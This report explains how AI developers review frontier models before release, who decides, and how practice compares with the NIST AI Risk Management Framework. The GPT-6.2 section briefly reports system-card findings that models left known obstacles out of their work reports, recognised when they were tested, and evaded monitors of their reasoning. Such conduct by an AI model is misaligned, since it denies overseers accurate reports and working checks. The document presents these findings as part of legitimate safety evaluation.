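# How AI companies review the risks of their own systems before release, and who holds them to account

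## What a pre-deployment review is and why companies carry out their own

In a pre-deployment review, a developer judges the risks of an AI system and decides whether to release it. For the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the chatbots and software agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developer usually runs this review. Its staff choose the tests, interpret the results and decide how much risk is acceptable, and the company earns money from the product they approve. Outside specialists often contribute tests, but on terms they have negotiated with the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that drew on more than 100 experts, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

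Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains face more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do. They added that in many sectors such oversight began only after a major disaster.

AI companies review their own systems partly because their employees have access that outsiders lack, and partly because few laws give the job to anyone else. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) noted that outside auditors can usually only send inputs to a finished model and read its outputs, because companies guard training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Employees can examine all of this, and they can do so while the company is still free to change or drop the product.

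Brundage and colleagues called this arrangement a structural conflict of interest. A company racing for market position also decides when its own product is too risky to sell, and its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the remedy they propose, which is more outside auditing. But the conflict they describe follows from the company's position and would exist even if everyone acted in good faith. They also identified a weakness that good motives would not fix, which is that developers have a limited view of what their systems will do in the outside world, and close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts.

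A review also depends on whose risk the reviewers have in mind. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines risk in the usual way, as the size of a harm combined with its likelihood. But it cautions that a technology company may take the word to mean risk to its business, finances or reputation, while the public thinks of risk to people.

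### Review, evaluation, red teaming, audit and certification

The Ada Lovelace Institute found no common vocabulary in this field, and writers still use "assessment", "evaluation" and "audit" almost interchangeably. The differences matter because a company can truthfully report that it has done one while readers assume it has done another. Suppose a company has built a chatbot and wants to know whether it would help somebody make a biological weapon.

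An evaluation is a test that measures something about a model or system. SecureBio, an outside group that tests AI models for biological risk, ran evaluations on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored 68% on a test of niche biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship. It also beat every human expert on all four of the group's knowledge tests. Another kind of evaluation, the uplift study, compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only, say, the internet. This comes closer to measuring the real concern, because a model that can answer hard questions may not enable a novice to build anything.

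In red teaming, people or automated programs search for a system's failures by acting as attackers and trying to get around its defences. For the chatbot, a red team might spend a week rephrasing forbidden requests, then report which versions worked. If none did, that would be only limited evidence that the chatbot was safe. Bengio and colleagues warned that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or time, and that the results depend on who the attackers are, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

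An audit is a check against stated criteria. Raji and colleagues took their definition from a software engineering standard, which describes an audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to regulations, standards, plans or procedures. An auditor in the example would start from a rule, perhaps the company's own promise to test every major model for biological risk and to restrict access if the results were bad, and check the records to see whether staff had kept it. The auditor would then report whether the company had conformed. A company with undemanding rules can therefore pass an honest audit. Sources differ on who carries out an audit and when. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats audits of algorithms as outside scrutiny that mostly happens once a system is in use, whereas Raji and colleagues had in mind employees working before launch.

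Certification goes a step further because a recognised body formally attests that a product meets a standard, often before it can be sold. The chatbot would receive a certificate or be refused one. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, recommended mandatory independent evaluation or certification for some high-risk AI systems. For some of them, this evaluation or certification would take place before release, as it already does in certain other sectors.

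In the review, the company uses whatever evidence these activities have produced to decide whether to release, restrict, delay or abandon the chatbot. A single test covers only part of a risk assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most methods share five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and telling others about them.

A pre-deployment review requires judgement as well as measurement, as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. In its account of the launch, OpenAI classed the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the associated risks. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the model on a set of hazardous biology prompts and found that it refused 66% of them, while the best-performing models refuse more than 90%. It handled 99% of the safe prompts correctly. SecureBio's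 results don't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because SecureBio measured refusals on one set of prompts and OpenAI judged its safeguards as a whole. But someone at the company still has to decide whether a 66% refusal rate is enough, because the test results can't settle that.

### The terms that appear in a release decision

A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model plus everything the company adds to it, such as the chat interface, the tools it can operate, and the filters that screen questions and answers. Testers need to know which one they are testing. For SecureBio's pre-release tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology queries so that the testers could examine the model itself. SecureBio also tested a variant that had no trained tendency to refuse. On one hazardous task, the launch version refused, while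 the variant set a new high score. Both versions had the underlying ability, but testing only the launch version would have missed it.

Deployment means putting a system into use, whether or not the public has access to it. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often well before any release. Brundage and colleagues argued that harm can arise from a model used only internally, so a review timed to the public launch comes too late for some purposes. Practice has begun to change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model describes an evaluation of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, that can block OpenAI's own staff from using it.

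A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's rules call for stronger protection or a halt. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but applied the stricter treatment anyway. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies did the same in 2025, when their tests could not rule out the danger. This is cautious, but it means that companies often treat a threshold as crossed because they are unsure what a model can do, not because they have shown that it has the dangerous ability.

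Safeguards are measures meant to reduce a model's risk, such as training it to refuse, filtering for misuse, monitoring and security against theft. They can block harmless requests along with dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. For Fable 5, that would include the chance that somebody gets past the block. A company that releases a model accepts this residual risk, rather than the risk the model's raw ability would pose without safeguards.

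Companies publish the results in two kinds of document. One is the system card, which accompanies a model and describes its tests, their results and its safeguards. Companies can revise a system card after publishing it. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add, among other things, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

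A risk report is a developer's written argument about the overall risk from its models, issued with a release or at intervals. In one such report, Anthropic's chapter on new chemical and biological weapons describes the threat, the models' current abilities and the company's countermeasures, then assesses the overall risk. Developers can revise these assessments over time. In a system card for two later models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It referred readers to its August 2026 risk report for the reason, which was greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

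### From model cards to state laws

The system card grew out of the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. The card would list the uses the model was intended for and those it was unfit for, describe the data and performance measures, and break down the results by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, alone and in combination. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, were responding to a series of failures that had been discovered only after people were harmed. Commercial face recognition systems, for instance, had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who went on to document their errors on darker-skinned women. A model card informs buyers or regulators but does not commit the developer to any decision,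 and Mitchell and colleagues stated explicitly that companies need not reveal proprietary training methods.

A year later Raji and her co-authors, an overlapping group that again worked mostly at Google, proposed a five-stage procedure for reaching a decision. They wanted a dedicated team of employees to audit a product throughout its development, and they described the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

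1. *Scoping.* The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could affect, and confirm which of the company's declared principles apply.
2. *Mapping.* They work out who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering that lists the foreseeable ways a design can go wrong.
3. *Artifact collection.* They gather the documents that development should have left behind, including model cards, and may make the product team write the missing ones.
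4. *Testing.* They try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection.* They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, draw up a plan of repairs with the engineers and file the whole record, so that a later reader can reconstruct the key decisions.

The paper tests the procedure on two invented clients. One wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the resulting advice was to retrain the model on more varied faces and let customers opt in. The other wanted software to screen families for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. That audit might stall or end the project. Because both clients are fictional, the paper shows how an internal audit could stop a launch but gives no evidence that one would. It acknowledges that internal auditors share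 an organisational interest with the people they audit, and that the exercise can become reputation management. It also leaves unresolved how to answer engineers who ask what level of performance is acceptable.

Companies attempt one, for a narrower set of dangers, in the frontier safety frameworks they began to publish in 2023. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. (NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, the same year.) Bengio and colleagues described the core of frontier safety frameworks as "if-then commitments": if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use a weapon of mass harm, then the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and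 autonomous behaviour. Only a minority address discrimination, which had been the main focus of the model card.

Each company writes its own thresholds, and the same term can mean different things at different companies. In the framework versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, a "High" rating meant "do not release" at Meta, while at OpenAI it meant that the company must have safeguards and security controls in place. Unlike aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks usually do not put a number on acceptable risk. Raji and colleagues cited the aerospace standard for critical systems, which sets a maximum failure probability of one in a billion per hour of use.

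At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says the frameworks became an established institution at that meeting and calls them a mainstream signal of responsible risk management. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, but they found few outside checks on compliance and cited a study showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary pledges unevenly. California's SB 53, the first of the state laws, followed in 2025. It requires frontier developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents, but leaves them to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

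Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences, so disclosure alone is not enough. Goodman described it as a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences such as liability or regulation. A company's own review supplies much of the information at the start of that chain. How far anyone should rely on that review depends on whether the evidence is strong enough to support the company's conclusion, whether the reviewers are independent enough to reach an unwelcome one, and whether anyone outside the company has the power to object.

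## How a company decides to release a model, step by step

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions, Astra and Sol. The rules for that decision come from its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. In a companion document published in May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach and explained how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, follow much the same steps under their own rules. The companies differ mostly in who makes the decision and what the public learns about it afterwards.

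### GPT-6.2, from the choice of risks to publication

OpenAI had chosen the risks long before it built the model. Its framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up or take over AI research. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure people in their thousands, or cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that slowly made millions of people more isolated would probably not qualify, because the harm would not be sudden, and OpenAI would have to deal with it under other policies.

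OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "High" as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" as one that could open new routes. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it.

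Testing begins with automated evaluations, because they are inexpensive and staff can run them often. Before each one, OpenAI sets a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. If the model gets that score or the results are unclear, staff can follow up with slower work such as red teaming or trials with human experts. They put the findings in a capabilities report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from across the company. The committee judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

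OpenAI found that both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to the system card as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public that reached High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that level as having about the same effect as giving each of its researchers in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

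A company may still release a model that has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with its previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then set out a plan for staggered access, in which a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by people doing defensive work. OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. By then it had decided that GPT-6 Astra did meet the Critical threshold, because with the right tools the model could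 find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

The next step is to assess the safeguards. For GPT-6.2, one part of this work has a dated record. SecureBio, a biological testing group, got access to the new Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, SecureBio submitted its final report on November 13, and the model launched on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that, with the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant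 that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would have had some protection even without the fix, but from only one of the two layers of defence OpenAI had intended.

That is good evidence that an outside test can change a product before launch, but the change was small and did not risk delaying the launch. SecureBio also had only 18 days from first access to final report, and just a week with the updated versions.

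OpenAI's staff make the case for the safeguards in a second internal report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group can recommend approving the release, running more tests or adding protections, but it cannot block a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms.

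The board of directors sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee, together with the full board, would have authority to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. But the framework does not require the board to vote on each model, so the chief executive's decision stands if the directors do nothing.

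The last step is publication. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its findings on each tracked capability and its reasons for deploying the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes several unwelcome results. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI disclosed that both versions of GPT-6.2 were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It also disclosed that the models had become easier to trick into answering high-risk requests, and that it had adjusted their refusals in response. Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. The card also has a public change log, so readers can follow later corrections.

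Readers learn much less about the decision itself. In the passage on thresholds, OpenAI writes only that "we determined" the levels. It keeps an internal record of the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. But OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish disagreements within the group, or between the group and the chief executive, so if a member had argued for a delay in November, the company would not have had to mention it in the system card.

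OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, describes three stages, the last of which is public release. Researchers first confine a new model to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The company then tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour while employees use it.

### Anthropic and the biology threshold for Claude Fable 5.2

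Anthropic follows its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, reorganised the policy around risk reports. When Anthropic releases a new model between reports, it explains in the system card how the model changes the latest assessment.

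The decision to proceed rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to ensure that the company designs and follows the policy properly. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee them. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and select members of its board. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, version 3.2, dated April 29, 2026, expanded the trust's role by letting the trustees request an outside review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and by entitling them to regular briefings. None of these changes lets the trustees veto a launch.

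Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, shows how a single threshold decision works. The risk was that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes two thresholds for this risk, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, create something new and far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In November, Anthropic had to decide whether the new model had reached CB-2.

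One of the tests put experts to work with the model on difficult research problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card. Participants worked on one of two scenarios, the first about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the second about rare earths. They had 16 hours, and graders then scored their reports. The results pointed in two directions:

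- Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said that they could not have finished in the time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario.
- The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant, and it overestimated how original its small variations on existing work were.

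Anthropic concluded from this exercise that the model was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The reasoning is plausible, since a team trying to build an unprecedented weapon would need the judgement that the model lacked. But the decision depends heavily on the low feasibility scores, because the other measures were rising quickly.

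Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed it. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic published a threshold in words and results in numbers, but no rule connecting them. A feasibility score of 5 might have triggered CB-2 or led to another round of discussion. There is a case for leaving room for judgement, since a company that commits to a number in advance could later find that it chose the wrong test. But then the decision depends on the people who make it, and an outsider can't check whether they would have reached the same one whatever the results. It is a separate question whether tests like this one can support the conclusion at all.

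Anthropic then decided to release two products. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, to all users. It reserved Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for organisations that apply through its verification programmes for biomedical and security work. The company accepted a further residual risk with Mythos, that it might approve the wrong applicant or that an approved organisation might lose control of its access.

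Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in publishing disagreement. In October 2025 it released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, along with critiques by its own stress-testing team and by METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models. The Fable 5.2 system card also has sections on testing by METR and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These publications show where particular reviewers disagreed with the company's analysis, but they do not establish a general rule that the company will publish an employee's objection to a launch.

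### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026), Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It runs tests throughout a model's development that should give early warning when the model approaches one. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before Google releases the model widely.

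Google DeepMind's releases depend on the approval of its governance body, which on paper puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation that the chief executive can reject. How much this difference matters depends on who belongs to Google DeepMind's governance body and whom they answer to, and the company's framework gives few details about either. Version 2.0, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates to February 4, 2025, listed three internal councils that might approve the company's response when a model reached an alert level, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomed the new version's additional tier of capability levels and its tighter security standard, which covers insiders and well-funded criminal groups. But it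 described the new governance section as thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind does not commit to publishing dissent from within the approving body.

Other developers have written shorter rules, among them Microsoft, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which all published or revised theirs in 2025.

Under Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, the executive officers responsible for AI governance make the final decision on release or delegate it. Staff must first send them a written recommendation arguing that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, gives the decision to a leadership team. After product staff and reviewers from several disciplines have examined the remaining risk,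 the team can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which sets numerical limits. Its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects, and should lie less than half the time on a benchmark that tests whether models stay honest under pressure. An outsider could in principle check whether a model had met those limits, which is more than anyone can do with CB-2. The numbers are only as good as the tests behind them, however, and a limit of one lie in two is hardly demanding. xAI said that it would assign risks to named "risk owners" among its staff, but it did not describe a separate group that could advise against a release.

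| Company | Rules | Who makes the final decision | Who can advise against release | What happens to a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Safety Advisory Group | Internal record of the group's reasoning; no duty to publish |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal and outside reviewers; the trustees can request a review | Some critiques published; no general duty to publish internal dissent |
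| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Internal governance body | Staff who assess the safety case | No duty to publish |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Staff who prepare the recommendation | No duty to publish |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Leadership team | Reviewers from several disciplines | No duty to publish |
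| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Not stated | No separate body described | No duty to publish |

At all of these companies, the people who advise on a release work for the people who approve it, except for outside reviewers and Anthropic's trustees. An adviser whose advice is rejected can usually only raise the matter internally, go to the board if there is a way to reach it, or leave. Companies have overruled such advice or rewritten the rules before a launch, which shows how much the process depends on the decision-maker's restraint.

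### How companies review ordinary product features

Most of what an AI company launches never goes through this process. A new way of recommending videos, or a chatbot added to a messaging app, may use a model that has already passed its frontier review, or one too weak to need it. The likely harms are also different, and include leaks of personal data, content unsuitable for children, and discrimination. Companies handle these through product reviews, which are far more numerous and usually much quicker. Google has both kinds of review. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, by two Google executives (Richardson and King, 2026), presents the work on products as an application of the company's AI Principles, and Google DeepMind describes its frontier framework as a complement to those wider practices.

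Meta is the best-documented example of how such reviews are changing. In May 2025 Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of the US broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. For years human reviewers had checked new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy and to users, and had to approve an update before a team could launch it to billions of people. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required privacy reviews.

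Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an immediate decision. The software identifies the areas of risk and lists requirements, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has met them. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it raises new risks or the team asks for a review. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still deal with novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

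Meta had a reasonable case for some of this. A company that changes its products thousands of times a year can't have a committee review every minor change, and reviewers who spend their days on trivial changes have less time for dangerous ones. But the product team supplies the answers that determine whether a project counts as low-risk, and it has every reason to want a quick launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company's past self-assessments had turned into box-ticking. An audit can catch a bad automated decision, but often only after the feature has reached users.

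Human reviewers don't guarantee a good decision either. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta standards that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The reviewers had considered the risk and permitted it in writing, so the fault was in their judgement, not in a missing step.

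Organisations that buy or adapt AI systems also have to sort risky uses from routine ones. In *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2024), the Future of Privacy Forum, a US research group, found that companies' assessments commonly follow four steps: starting the assessment, gathering information about the model and system, weighing risks against benefits, and choosing and testing ways to manage the risks. A routine tool can go ahead after a light check, while a sensitive one goes to more senior staff or to a group drawn from several departments. As with Meta's approach, most projects get little attention, and the process depends just as heavily on somebody recognising a risky use at the start.

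The companies in that study struggled to get the information they needed from the developers of the models they used, and to tell when they had reduced a risk far enough. A hospital that builds a patient service on someone else's model can't repeat the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. It has to start from what the developer chose to publish, so any mistake in the developer's review can pass into the hospital's assessment.

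## What the NIST framework asks for and how company reviews compare

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance. Its stated purpose is to help organisations manage the many risks of AI and to promote trustworthy systems. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI, so the hospital and the developer whose model it uses could both work from it. Congress had called for such a resource in a 2020 law, and NIST published the framework in January 2023 after three workshops and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

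NIST defines risk by likelihood and severity, and it counts harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment. It also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. A hospital chatbot that gave excellent advice but leaked patients' records would fall short on privacy, but a frontier safety framework probably wouldn't cover that failure.

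### The four functions and the profile for generative AI

The NIST framework divides AI risk management into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to advise patients on whether they need to see a doctor.

- *Govern* covers the organisation as a whole. The hospital writes its policies, assigns responsibilities, trains staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans for a failure in a supplier's model.
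- *Map* establishes the context. Staff work out who will use the chatbot, what it is for and whom a wrong answer could hurt. By the end they should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- *Measure* covers testing, both before deployment and regularly afterwards. The hospital might check how often the chatbot misses an emergency, and whether it does so more often for some groups of patients.
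- *Manage* is where the hospital ranks the risks, decides whether to proceed and acts on what it has found.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) explains that these actions are not a checklist. Organisations may choose which subcategories to use, and once they have a governance structure they may perform the functions in any order. NIST's Playbook, which suggests actions for each outcome, is also voluntary. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say that they use the framework and have few steps in common.

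The general framework predates most of the systems discussed so far, so NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* dates the profile's release to July 26, 2024. The profile covers 12 risks, and NIST suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. The risks listed in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, include confabulation (false statements presented as fact), data privacy, harmful bias, intellectual property, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

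The profile and the companies' frameworks overlap most clearly on weapons information. But this is one of 12 entries in the profile, whereas biological and chemical weapons are one of only three dangers that OpenAI tracks in its framework.

### The outcomes that bear on a release decision

Six of the 72 subcategories bear directly on whether to release a system, and the wording of most of them leaves the company considerable discretion.

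In Map 1.5, NIST asks the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. NIST's Playbook chapter *Govern* describes a typical approach, which is to multiply the impact of a harm by its likelihood and place the score on a scale that can be as simple as red, amber and green. If the hospital expects 50,000 conversations a year and estimates that its chatbot will miss an emergency in one out of 10,000, it should expect five missed emergencies a year. The hospital still has to decide whether five is acceptable. Most users of the framework would start with Map and go on to Measure, so they would decide before seeing the test results, when they are less tempted to choose a tolerance that the system happens to meet.

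The tolerance comes up again in Measure 2.6, probably the most demanding passage in the framework for anyone about to launch a system. NIST asks the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the tolerance, and that it can fail safely. An organisation that never set a tolerance can't meet this requirement.

In Measure 1.3, NIST asks that assessments regularly involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". A company can therefore achieve this outcome using only its own employees, provided that they did not build the product. NIST notes that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but it does not require outside review.

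The companies' frameworks are similarly flexible. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with international risk management standards. It found that the frameworks tend to provide for consulting outsiders but differ on what triggers the consultation and how much the outsiders do.

Under Manage 1.1, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-1.1*, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The accompanying note describes formally weighing the system's risks against its benefits, and adds that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. Frontier reviews rarely start from that question. OpenAI's committee judges whether safeguards have reduced a danger far enough, but it does not have to show that the model is needed. Microsoft comes closer to the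 NIST approach because its staff must argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Under the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, as archived in AGORA, a decision to deploy should also take account of the views of "a broad set of interested parties", a wider group than a company committee would normally include.

In Manage 1.4, NIST asks the organisation to document the residual risk to those who acquire the system and to its end users. This wording suits a hospital that buys a model and offers it to patients. It poorly covers the worst risks from frontier models, because most victims of a biological attack would be neither customers nor users. A company that took Manage 1.4 literally could leave out the risk to these people, although NIST's general definition of harm includes society as a whole.

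In Govern 2.3, NIST asks executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. This stops a company from leaving those decisions to an engineer or to software, but it does not create accountability, because NIST gives nobody the power to question the executives or impose consequences.

The table sets these six outcomes against the companies' frameworks and against what they and their assessors have published about recent releases.

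| NIST outcome | What frontier safety frameworks provide | What published documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerance | OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm; Microsoft requires a low or medium remaining risk; xAI sets numerical limits | For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic published a threshold in words and results in numbers, but no rule connecting them |
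| Measure 2.6: demonstrate that residual risk is within the tolerance | OpenAI's staff argue in a report that the safeguards are adequate, and a committee judges whether they are; Google DeepMind requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical level | OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards sufficiently minimised the biological and chemical risks; SecureBio later found that the model refused 66% of a set of hazardous biology prompts |
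| Measure 1.3: involve assessors who did not build the system | OpenAI provides for outside evaluation and stress-testing; Anthropic and Microsoft provide for input from outside experts | SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release; METR and the UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5.2 |
| Manage 1.1: decide whether to proceed | OpenAI's chief executive decides after a committee gives advice; a Google DeepMind governance body must find a safety case adequate | Anthropic released one model as two products and reserved the version with looser safeguards for approved organisations |
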